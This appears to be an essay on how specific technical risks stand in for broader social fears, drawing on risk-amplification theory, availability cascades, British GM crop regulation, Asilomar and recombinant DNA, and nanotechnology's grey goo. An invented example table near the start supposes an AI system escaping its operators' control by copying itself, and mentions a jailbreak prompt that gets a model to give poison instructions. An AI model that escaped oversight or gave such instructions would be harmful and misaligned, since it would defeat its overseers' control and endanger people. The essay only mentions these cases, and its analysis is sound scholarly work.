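# How narrow technical safety concerns become public proxies for wider fears

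## What it means for a technical risk to stand in for a wider fear

Public disputes about a new technology often focus on specific dangers. In the 1970s, when biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another (recombinant DNA), the danger was that a microbe might escape from a laboratory. Scientists kept mostly to that question when they met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on rules. For nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, the danger was for a time a swarm of self-copying machines. For artificial intelligence, the dangers since about 2015 have been human extinction, chatbots that users trick into giving forbidden answers, and faked video. Many people who argue about such dangers also have broader worries about who owns the technology, who agreed to it, and whether anyone could still stop it. Risk researchers have tried for decades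 to explain how the specific dangers and the broader worries become connected, and they disagree.

A technical risk claim states that a defined technology could cause a defined harm by a defined route, and it can in principle be measured or tested. Risk assessors usually express the risk as the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In *Emerging technologies and risk*, the sociologist Szerszynski gives the example that a 1% chance of 100 deaths equals a 50% chance of two. Diffuse anxiety is unease about a technology with no single harm, cause or remedy, such as a fear of losing control or one's livelihood. A proxy, or stand-in, is a specific concern that people argue about partly because it represents broader ones.

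The last definition includes the word "partly" because someone can sincerely believe a technical claim, and be right about it, even when it also stands in for another concern. That other concern is not always vague. Szerszynski lists global equity and the concentration of power among the concerns that do not reduce to physical harm, and those are ordinary political objections. The examples below are invented.

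| | Technical risk claim | Diffuse anxiety | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction probability | There is a 10% chance that an AI system will escape its operators' control by copying itself and kill everyone by 2100 | Nobody is steering this | Two people dispute whether the figure is 10% or 1%, when their real quarrel is over whether companies should be racing at all |
| Jailbreak | A certain prompt gets a certain model to give working instructions for a poison | The makers do not control what they sell | A critic of the industry's power presents one such prompt as the whole case against a company |
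| Deepfake | A faked video of a candidate, released the night before a vote, could change the result | Nothing on a screen can be believed any more | People who resent the hold of social media on politics campaign for a ban on faked video |

### Social amplification

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sets out to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes produce very large public reactions. Its main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The release of radioactivity was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that ran the plant, brought stricter regulation to the whole industry, and may have raised public concern about the unrelated fields of chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

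Kasperson and colleagues borrowed their model from communications theory, in which a signal changes a little at every relay. In the first stage, news of a leak, an accident or a worrying study passes through what they call amplification stations, which include the scientist who writes the assessment, the responsible agency, the news media, activist groups, and friends and neighbours. People at each station filter the news, decode it, apply mental shortcuts, attach values to it, check their reading with their peers, decide what to do, and act. The signal can weaken as well as strengthen, which is how they explain the public's mild interest in indoor radon and in driving without a seat belt. In the second stage, these reactions have effects such as lost sales, lawsuits, new rules and distrust. Other people notice those effects and react in turn, and the disturbance spreads to other firms and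 technologies.

A small accident can raise a wider fear through what risk researchers call its signal value, which is what people infer from it about the hazard and those managing it. A train wreck may kill many people but disturb few beyond their families, because everyone understands trains. A small accident in a reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory can alarm a whole country, because people take it as evidence that nobody understands or controls the system. A dispute between scientists over one epidemiological study can likewise suggest to the public that the experts do not understand the hazard.

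Later evidence supports the relay part of the model. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite a 2015 experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which perceived risk grew as a message on a controversial topic passed along a chain of people. The result does not show whether a broader worry drove the growth. A standing complaint about the amplification metaphor, made in a commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research body, is that it leaves unclear whether a risk gets "louder or riskier", that is, whether coverage grows out of proportion or the hazard itself increases. Kasperson and colleagues allow for both. The hazard itself can increase when, for example, protesters block a lorry carrying hazardous waste and make an accident more likely.

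### Availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein start from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. They ask how a whole society comes to have the same examples in mind.

Kuran and Sunstein illustrate the process with four people. A and B say that a local waste dump is dangerous. C doubts it but endorses the alarm to avoid looking stupid or callous. D finds that everyone who has spoken is worried and becomes worried herself, although she would have felt safe had C spoken honestly. C acted to protect his reputation, while D acted on what looked like information, and together they made the danger easier for the next person to call to mind. In Solomon Asch's experiment on judging the length of lines, which Kuran and Sunstein cite, a third of subjects gave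 a plainly wrong answer after a unanimous group had done so. The rate fell below 1% when a single member of the group dissented, so C's failure to voice his doubt matters a great deal.

Kuran and Sunstein's example is Love Canal, a disused waterway near Niagara Falls where a chemical company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. A neighbourhood later grew up around it, and in 1976 the canal overflowed. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door, organised a petition and once took two coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. Kuran and Sunstein call people in her role availability entrepreneurs. The authorities agreed to relocate 239 families and later some 700 more, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for spending $1.6 billion on waste sites over five years. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that it had found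 no evidence of contamination in 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone. In 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems.

Wider fears play a smaller part here than in the amplification model, but an entrepreneur still cannot start a cascade about just any danger. Kuran and Sunstein describe an "availability market", in which the state of a society at a given time determines which dangers can catch on. In the America of the 1990s, nuclear power could catch on, but sugar or dinner candles could not. Prior unease determines the choice of hazard, but Kuran and Sunstein say little about what that unease consists of.

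### When only risk arguments count

Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, looks for the cause in the institutions that receive the public's complaints. He makes roughly the following argument in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (Wynne, 2008) and, with co-authors, in several works. Scientists and companies promise a future built on some new technology, and nobody opens that promise to public debate. When people do raise questions, policy institutions recognise almost none except those about risk, which they appoint experts to answer. Anyone with a different objection must then drop it or restate it as a claim about risk. Officials take the restated objection at face value, conclude that the public has overestimated the danger, and offer more reassurance. This doesn't address people's original objection, and they now also resent not being listened to.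 Conflicts over what sort of society people want are, in Wynne's words, "left to be conducted indirectly, in the name of science".

Wynne argues that every citizen is qualified to help decide what the issue is, which comes before any calculation. Critics accuse him of romanticising ordinary people, and the philosopher Martin Kusch took him to mean that any citizen is fit to judge the likelihood of a reactor explosion. Wynne replies that he never claimed this. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans are harder to answer. As Wynne reports their view, political questions about a technology belong to parliaments and other democratic bodies, and experts should settle whether it is safe. A narrow expert committee does no damage if those bodies do take up the political questions, but whether they do has to be checked case by case.

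### British GM crops

Britain regulated genetically modified (GM) crops under the Environmental Protection Act 1990, which put a European directive of the same year into effect. The Act set up an expert body, the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), which assessed crops one at a time for risks to human health and the environment. For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White, Wynne and colleagues interviewed ten people who had been close to these events, including ACRE's former chair, John Beringer.

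Beringer said that approving a single crop was easy. With GM maize, ACRE could see no risk to people and no serious risk to the environment. He found it harder to judge the combined effect of many approvals. One variety of insect-resistant oilseed rape would cover a small share of the land and kill a small share of the insects, so birds would lose little food. If every farmer grew such crops, he said, the effect would be enormous. "Where is the mechanism to put it all together?" he asked. Genes could also combine. Anyone introducing a fourth variety would have to consider how its gene might interact with those of three earlier ones, and he thought nobody had come near to solving that problem. Julie Hill, a former member of the committee, added that ACRE had put so many conditions on field trials that it learned nothing from them about farming on a commercial scale. These are ecological questions,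 so the committee's remit excluded some of the science as well as the politics.

Kearnes and colleagues list what troubled people about genetically modified crops: that government and companies had already made the decision, that shoppers would lose their choice, that the crops were unnatural, and that corporations would control the food supply. ACRE, the committee that advised ministers on the crops' safety, could weigh none of this, so in their view arguments about safety came to "stand-in for a host of other unacknowledged concerns". Beringer, who had seen the arrangement from inside, said ministers wanted "a system that relieved them of having to make decisions". They kept asking the committee whether a crop was safe, and it could only reply that there are always risks and that these looked low.

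European law gave governments the same incentive. A country could ban an approved crop only by producing new scientific information that showed a risk. According to van Zwanenberg's *The unravelling of technocratic orthodoxy?*, the Italian parliament worried about dependence on multinational firms, which regulators had no power to consider. Germany, France, Austria and Italy all declared bans in the 2000s. The European food safety agency found the evidence insufficient every time, and the European Commission ruled the bans illegal, but none of the four countries backed down.

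Wider objections to GM food had almost no official outlet in Britain. The country held a consensus conference in the mid-1990s and a national biotechnology conference in 1997, but Kearnes and colleagues found that neither fed into any visible policy. People could, however, object as shoppers. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) found that people wanted labels on GM food partly so that they could boycott it and send manufacturers a message about matters other than health. Large European retailers did pledge to keep GM ingredients out of their own brands. This is some evidence against the view that the public could express these objections only in the language of risk.

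People in the industry gave a different explanation. Nigel Poole, formerly chief bio-scientist at Zeneca, blamed "downright lies" fed to a frightened public, and other interviewees complained of distortion by campaigners and the press. Their explanation is close to Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade, with the entrepreneurs as villains. Kearnes and colleagues reply that the campaigners were late. Greenpeace acted against a shipment of GM soya in 1996 but did not know what to do next, and Friends of the Earth took up the issue only in 1998. By this account, the national groups were following an unease that small new networks had already voiced. This is a fair reply to Poole but a weaker one to Kuran and Sunstein, who allow that anyone may be an availability entrepreneur, in a household as well as in an organisation. It also rests partly on campaigners' accounts of themselves and on the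 researchers' own experience.

Better evidence comes from the 55 focus group sessions that Marris and colleagues ran in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain in 1998 and 1999. Participants asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit, who had decided, and whether regulators could stand up to large companies. They asked much the same things in Spain, where there had been almost no public controversy, as in Britain, where there was a furious one. If media coverage or campaigning had created the concerns, one would expect a larger difference. (The teams used a common discussion guide, which may have pushed the results together. The researchers considered this and thought it unlikely.)

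Yet some of the public concern about GM safety does seem to have been about safety, and not merely a cover for politics. In the same study, Marris and colleagues list ten "myths" about the public, one of which is that opposition comes from "other" factors, ethical or political. Their participants also asked whether anyone had seriously assessed the risks, and they answered partly from what they knew of how institutions behave. They remembered that officials had insisted beef was safe during the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis. For someone who reasons this way, a company's hold over its regulator is a reason to expect the regulator to miss a hazard, so the political worry is part of how they estimate the risk. Well-informed people also doubted the safety system. The STEPS Centre, a British research group, reports that regulators, industry and environmental groups met several times in the 1990s,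 and that none of the three was confident in the regulation of GM organisms. In the MORI survey behind Ipsos' *GM Food*, 85% of respondents thought too little was known about long-term effects on health, while only 36% opposed GM food.

### Where the accounts conflict

Kuran and Sunstein see the problem as public reactions that outrun the evidence, though they concede that availability campaigns often do good by forcing attention to neglected problems. Wynne blames institutions whose view is too narrow to recognize what the public is objecting to. Kasperson and colleagues, like Kuran and Sunstein, start with minor risks that cause major alarm, but they deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. They count scientists and agencies among the amplifiers, and they argue that amplification can correct a technical estimate, which leaves out real harms such as lost trust.

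The two views conflict most over remedies. Kuran and Sunstein want to insulate civil servants better from mass pressure through more peer review, more cost-benefit analysis and a public database of scientific findings on risk. If Wynne is right, this insulation would shut out the remaining objections and deepen the quarrel. The two views also lead to different readings of Love Canal. In 1998 Gibbs wrote that the episode had taught residents that government protects people only when they force it to. Kuran and Sunstein quote this as an example of her excesses, but on Wynne's view it would describe what the dispute had been about.

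Both explanations can be true because they answer somewhat different questions. A committee's remit can explain why opponents of GM crops talked about safety when they also cared about ownership, but not why the row broke out in the later 1990s, six years or more after the rules came in. Explaining the timing requires events, such as the first soya shipments and the BSE crisis, and some process by which alarm spreads. Why the remits stay narrow is also disputed. Van Zwanenberg reports several views: that a single European market needs a single standard of assessment, that officials are disguising a policy of support for the industry, or that they sincerely believe science can define the issue. He adds the possibility that officials fear admitting uncertainty because they would then be asked why they support the technology at all.

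### Four signs of a proxy

A concern may be acting as a proxy if it persists after the technical question has been settled. The European bans outlasted every ruling against them, and fear of waste dumps outlasted the studies of Love Canal. But a concern may also persist because people haven't heard the answer or have good reason to distrust whoever gave it. A cascade can sustain a mistaken belief without any wider fear behind it. The settled question may also have been narrower than the one people were asking, as when ACRE cleared one crop and Beringer wondered about all of them.

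Another sign is that people raise other concerns when asked an open question about what bothers them, as they were in the focus groups. Their answers are good evidence that they have these other concerns but poor evidence that those concerns sustain the technical one, because most people can worry about two things at once and an open question invites them to list everything. Testing whether one concern sustains the other takes surveys and experiments designed for the purpose.

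Public attention may also fail to match recorded or estimated harm. Kuran and Sunstein observe that collisions with deer killed 100 people on American roads in 1996 but got little coverage compared with industrial waste. Such a mismatch has many possible explanations that don't involve a wider fear. Vivid events are easier to remember, and editors prefer them. People also reasonably care whether a risk is voluntary, familiar and fairly shared, which a count of deaths leaves out. And a new technology has no record of harm, so a mismatch between attention and past deaths is almost no evidence about its future danger.

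Finally, the forum may admit only technical arguments. This gives people a motive to recast their objections in technical terms, but it does not show that any particular person has done so. Regulators have limited remits for good reasons, one being that courts can then check their decisions, and a person who makes a technical argument to a technical committee may mean what he says. The bird charity RSPB, which pressed the case about farmland wildlife in 1998, presumably did so out of concern for birds. People rarely describe recasting their own objections. Doug Parr, Greenpeace's chief scientist, came close when he told Kearnes and colleagues that he would be wrong to dismiss values from the group's campaigning, but that its position "is about scientific risks". He explained that Greenpeace works all over the world and that ideas about what is natural do not translate well into Chinese; he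 did not blame ACRE.

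## How the recombinant DNA debate was confined to laboratory safety

The recombinant DNA dispute began with a planned experiment. Around 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to find out whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to put SV40's own genes into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). The bacteria would copy the genes as they multiplied, and she could then study how the virus turns cells cancerous.

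In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and SV40 can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Pollack feared that bacteria carrying the virus's genes might escape, settle in people and spread cancer. Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Fredrickson was himself involved in the events, as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981.

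A little evidence was relevant to Pollack's fear. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 in the 1950s, and the data available by 1973 showed no change in their cancer rate. Berg later had his staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to the virus, a sign of exposure, though nobody reported an illness. But this evidence concerned the virus itself, and the effects of gut bacteria carrying its genes were unknown because nobody had made such bacteria.

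Berg at first saw no real danger, but after consulting other scientists he postponed the *E. coli* step in the autumn of 1971. Mertz had more mixed reasons for stopping, which Yi (2025) reconstructs in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) she had taken a course in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed the medical, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation. She recalled having held "the radical point of view that we shouldn't go around developing genetic engineering". She took on the SV40 project anyway, partly for its value to cancer research. Pollack then raised a hazard she had not seriously considered, and her earlier unease returned. In 1972 she made the spliced DNA but sterilised it instead of putting it into bacteria. Her biohazard worry and her broader objection both gave her reason to stop, and she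 was open about having both.

### The 1974 moratorium

Gene splicing soon became easy. Mertz and a colleague found that an enzyme cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the enzyme to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic, and the combined ring made *E. coli* resistant to both. When Boyer described this at a conference in June, someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

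In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or similar DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories admitted relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", since there were few data. They also asked NIH to devise guidelines and proposed an international meeting for early 1975. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that researchers everywhere observed the moratorium.

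The letter contains nothing about patents, weapons or the alteration of human beings. Much of the narrowing had therefore happened before anyone reached Asilomar.

### What Asilomar left out

About 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists Berg had chosen, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT, opened the meeting. According to Yi, he ruled out discussion of the military's use of the new techniques and of their use to alter human beings, the second because its ethics and politics might obscure the discussion of biohazards.

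Berg and Maxine Singer, the NIH biochemist who organised the meeting with him and others, wrote twenty years later that they had left out ethical and legal questions deliberately. They gave three reasons. There was too little time, the applications were too speculative and remote to discuss, and the possible effects on public health were more urgent. (The programme did include an evening with lawyers, who spoke mostly about regulation and liability.)

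The participants had so little time that they barely finished the technical agenda, and on the last morning they voted on a statement whose final wording Cohen complained he had not seen. The claim that applications were remote is sound for the engineering of human beings but much weaker for industry. A Stanford student had proposed in 1969 that bacteria could be made to produce human hormones. A few weeks before the moratorium letter, the *New York Times* had described bacteria producing insulin for diabetics. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, three months before the meeting. Berg and Singer themselves recall that scientists at the time expected important products soon.

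Berg knew about the patent application and had reservations about it. He worried that publicity would derail the safety discussion, and few participants seem to have heard of the application. The historian Matthew Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, argues that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a get-rich-quick scheme. The narrow agenda protected the safety talks by leaving out a conflict of interest that outsiders would have wanted to know about.

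The organisers also wanted to keep the decision among scientists. Baltimore told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. One lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules. According to Fredrickson, the lawyers' evening session made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, criticised the meeting for its choice of participants, its limits on discussion and its handling of dissent, but conceded that a more open process risked losing control of the issues.

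Weapons may have been left off the agenda because a treaty seemed to have dealt with them, as Rice University reports in *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons, took effect a month after Asilomar. Susan Wright, a historian of gene-splicing policy, gives a less innocent explanation in an email that the campaign group Biosafety Now quotes in *spineless again*. She thinks the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to keep future military, industrial and medical uses out of it. Both explanations could be true, since people who wanted a short agenda had good reason to find the treaty reassuring. The reassurance was false, because the Soviet Union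 had recently begun a secret weapons programme. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

On the third morning the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists. Nine biologists at Harvard, MIT and Boston University had signed it, including Signer and Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. They did not believe that molecular biologists were capable "of wisely regulating this development alone", and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter, and the morning continued with scientific papers. The organisers had considered inviting Signer. When one of them asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms, he proposed a discussion of eugenics and of who controls research. They did not invite him. They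 did invite Beckwith, but he did not attend.

The panel of experts for this narrow question was also incomplete. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they probably had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists with a global view. Britain's GM crop committee later had a similar gap in expertise.

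### Physical and biological containment

According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants agreed that researchers should plan containment as an essential part of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

Physical containment means barriers between the organism and the outside world, which NIH later graded from P1 to P4. In a P3 laboratory, staff controlled who came in, hung a biohazard sign on the door during work, and kept the air pressure lower than outside so that air leaked inwards. P4 added airlocks, showers, a change of clothes, and treatment of waste and air.

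Biological containment means weakening the organism so that it dies if it gets out. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on the idea. Specialists in lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, worked late that night to design a safer carrier for foreign genes. NIH later graded biological containment too. Under a grade called EK2, researchers had to use specially weakened *E. coli*.

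Combining physical and biological containment was attractive because the probabilities of failure multiply. As a hypothetical example, if one experiment in 1,000 leaks and one in 10,000 uses bacteria able to survive outside, then one in 10 million releases a survivor. This holds only if the two failures are independent, and a careless laboratory could easily both leave a door open and use the wrong strain.

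On the last morning, Brenner asked for a vote on whether work should resume with appropriate safeguards, and an overwhelming majority voted yes. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the moratorium letter but now wanted research to resume without such categorical restrictions. An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and NIH published full guidelines in the summer of 1976.

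### Cambridge, Massachusetts

By then Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. On 8 June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix*, a local weekly, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, called for public hearings. Singer and the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne argued for the research. Its critics included Jonathan King of MIT, who had signed the open letter to Asilomar, and George Wald and Ruth Hubbard of Harvard. Footage in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) shows Vellucci telling Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who did not understand its abbreviations.

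Vellucci warned that scientists might make "a creation that slips beyond control". He had feuded with Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God's Law’*. A residents' committee wrote to the local paper that an accident with nuclear weapons would at least kill people quickly, while death from a DNA experiment might be slow and painful. Walter Gilbert, then a Harvard professor, remembers others who thought that moving genes between species broke God's law.

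In *Dealing With Experts*, Park and Thacher (1977), two members of Science for the People, offered a local explanation for the dispute. The universities had for years been expanding into working-class neighbourhoods and buying up factory sites, and residents saw the new laboratory as "another example of imperial decision-making". Berg also suspected that the dispute was about more than microbes. In a letter to Vellucci and the council, Berg (1976) warned against "self-appointed vigilante groups" that condemn research "on the pretext of imagined risk", and suggested that cooperation over safety might ease the old tensions between town and university. All three writers were taking sides, however, and nobody surveyed the residents. Vellucci's feud with Harvard is good evidence of his own motives, but he held only one of the council's nine votes.

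The dissident scientists had a real technical argument. NIH ranked experiments partly by whether the DNA came from "higher" or "lower" organisms, and in *Current Opinion* (1976), Science for the People objected that no measurement of risk supported the ranking. If the ranking was wrong, the supposedly safer experiments, which were done with almost no physical barriers, might be the more dangerous ones. The group also demanded that decisions about the research be made democratically. A year later Park and Thacher wrote that "the ultimate uses of recombinant DNA technology are probably the gravest threat", but that the experts' technical disagreements were most apparent over the immediate hazards. This is close to an insider's description of a proxy, in which the critics argued about hazards they did fear but feared the uses more.

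On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, and it later extended the moratorium by three months. It also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, to which the city manager appointed residents with no professional stake in the research, including a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, an engineer and a homemaker. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people. Because the board was limited to public health and safety, it could say whether the research was safe enough for Cambridge and on what conditions, but not who should profit from it or whether anyone should alter human genes.

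In January 1977 the board unanimously found that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. It wanted laboratories to monitor whether organisms escaped, and it urged the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry and keep a register of laboratory workers so that doctors could detect slow-acting harm. It also wrote that the controversy involved "profound philosophical issues that extend beyond the scope of our charge". Krimsky, who sat on the board, saw its report above all as a statement against elitism and self-regulation in science. Park and Thacher thought the board should have asked who stood to gain, but accepted that widening its own inquiry without a popular movement behind it would have been bizarre.

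The council turned the recommendations into an ordinance in February. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the ordinance allowed work up to P3 and EK2 containment, prohibited anything more dangerous, and created a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee the laboratories. The council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. He then voted for the ordinance, which passed unanimously, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

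### How the rules loosened

The case for relaxing the rules rested largely on K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, had studied what happens to it in the gut when people swallow it, and they told the Asilomar meeting that it was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. One of the working groups had made similar calculations, but Fredrickson says that the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on them. The calculations got more attention at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and as a result the possibility that K-12 could turn into a dangerous pathogen was no longer considered a serious hazard. Experts in infectious disease came to agree on this almost unanimously. The Asilomar meeting therefore had part of the answer to the narrow question in 1975, but few of its participants were specialists in the subject.

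NIH also supported experiments to measure the risk. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, studied polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents. They first measured how infectious the virus's DNA was without its protein coat. When injected into mice, the bare DNA was about 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than whole virus particles, though a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough on average. Animals that ate microgram quantities, at least about a thousand times as much, did not become infected. These results were reassuring about DNA in the gut, but they were a baseline and did not test bacteria carrying the virus's genes.

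Wright has attacked the design of the programme. Grist published excerpts from the transcript of a planning meeting at which scientists discussed using weakened bacteria. One said that known pathogens made more scientific sense but would take them "politically in the wrong direction", and another called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". If the planners did choose bacteria unlikely to do harm, a negative result would be little evidence about hardier strains, although it would still apply to the weakened ones that the guidelines required for many experiments. Grist also repeats Wright's claims that even these bacteria gave some test animals tumours and that the results never appeared in a major journal. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the papers that the group published in *Science* in 1979, which is a reason for caution about the first.

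NIH made its first major revision of the guidelines in December 1978 and then loosened them step by step. One reason was the discovery that animal genes contain interruptions, which a cell must edit out before it can use the gene. Bacteria cannot do this, so an animal gene placed in *E. coli* would not normally produce its protein. Commercial pressure was also growing. Three months before the revision, scientists at Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, had used bacteria to make human insulin. They had avoided the NIH restrictions by building an artificial gene, since the rules mainly covered natural DNA from animals and viruses. The timing fits both explanations, and both may be true.

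Not everyone obeyed the strict rules while they lasted. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach in February and kept working with the clones for about a month before the laboratory destroyed them. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

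### Two verdicts

Berg and Singer judged the approach a success. By 1995 researchers had carried out millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health, most of the work no longer needed regulation, and Congress had passed no restrictive law. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) also call Asilomar and the guidelines a "remarkable success story" and consider the fears of Frankenstein microbes greatly overstated.

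The lack of accidents is strong evidence that the organisms were less dangerous than Pollack had feared, but much weaker evidence that containment kept anyone safe. Harmless organisms would have left the same record without containment, and the laboratories that ignored the rules came to no known harm. Fredrickson thinks that the lack of accidents should not count at all in judging a decision made in 1975. A better argument for the organisers is that they chose a question that experiments could answer, unlike the question of who ought to own a gene, so the rules could be loosened as evidence came in.

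Fear of escaped microbes also faded once scientists had an answer, whereas the European bans on GM crops persisted. This suggests that many people had been worried about the microbes themselves. They continued to voice their other worries directly. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, protesters chanted "we will not be cloned" and carried a sign demanding public debate before private profit. In 1995, leaders from 80 faiths and denominations opposed patents on human genes and genetically engineered animals. That year, Berg and Singer discussed discrimination by insurers and the fear of a return to eugenics, and called for vigorous public debate on all these issues.

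Critics reply that the debate came too late. The historian Charles Weiner, whom the campaign site GMWatch (2025) quotes, said that Asilomar concentrated "on the means, not the ends". Cobb argues that people have to decide whether they want a technology before it becomes commercial, because large financial interests then make it very hard to restrict. Berg and Singer thought it premature to discuss applications in 1975. If Cobb is right, 1975 was close to the last good moment to discuss them, since Stanford had already applied for its patent and Boyer founded his company the following year. But his argument is stronger for patents than for human genetic engineering, which was decades away and which most countries later restricted.

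The omission of biological weapons from the debate may have mattered less than it seems in hindsight. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, says that people "completely ignored" deliberate misuse and thought almost entirely about accidents. But a discussion among biologists in California probably could not have stopped a secret Soviet weapons programme that a treaty did not stop. Discussing weapons might have made scientists more alert to the danger, and perhaps led them to press for inspections, which the treaty still lacks.

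In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents returned to Asilomar for an anniversary meeting with a far wider agenda, which included weapons, artificial intelligence, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and public control of biotechnology. Imperiale told NPR, in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), that leaving the matter to experts had been appropriate in 1975, when very few people could do the work, but that researchers should no longer decide alone. The wider agenda led to a less unified outcome. The 1975 meeting had ended with one vote on one statement, whereas the 2025 meeting produced 27 separate appeals, including a new condemnation of biological weapons, and each appeal needed the support of only a tenth of those attending. Cobb noticed that there was still no debate on human genetic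 engineering and little on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although neither subject had been ruled out and the organisers had explicitly raised the virus research.

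## How nanotechnology fears moved from self-replicating machines to toxic particles

The best-known danger of nanotechnology came from a machine that nobody had built, whereas biologists were already splicing genes when they began to worry about escaped microbes. Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "molecular assemblers" that would build products atom by atom, with perfect precision and no pollution. A few assemblers could not make useful quantities of anything, so they would first have to build more assemblers.

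Drexler supposed that each machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. At that rate, 36 doublings in ten hours would turn one machine into more than 68 billion. He calculated that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Unless someone had built in a stopping point, they would turn everything into a jumble of copies, which headlines later called "grey goo".

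The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the machines never run short of usable material or energy. *E. coli* can double nearly as fast, about every 20 minutes in good conditions, but it soon runs out of food.

### From Drexler's book to the British headlines

For more than a decade grey goo was mostly a subject for enthusiasts. Arie Rip and Marloes van Amerom trace its later history in a chapter of *Governing Future Technologies*, edited by Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues (2010). In 2000 Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, called for limits on several new technologies, and newspapers around the world picked up the image of grey goo. The villains of Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* are swarms that escape human control, though they are biological organisms made with nanotechnology, not Drexler's machines. Wolfgang Heckl, a nanoscientist, told a Canadian newspaper that frightened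 readers might telephone their senators and so endanger research funding.

On 27 April 2003 the *Mail on Sunday* reported on its front page that Prince Charles, then heir to the British throne, saw grey goo as a threat to the world. The chemist Harry Kroto accused him of "a complete disconnection from reality". Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, publicly denied that grey goo was feasible.

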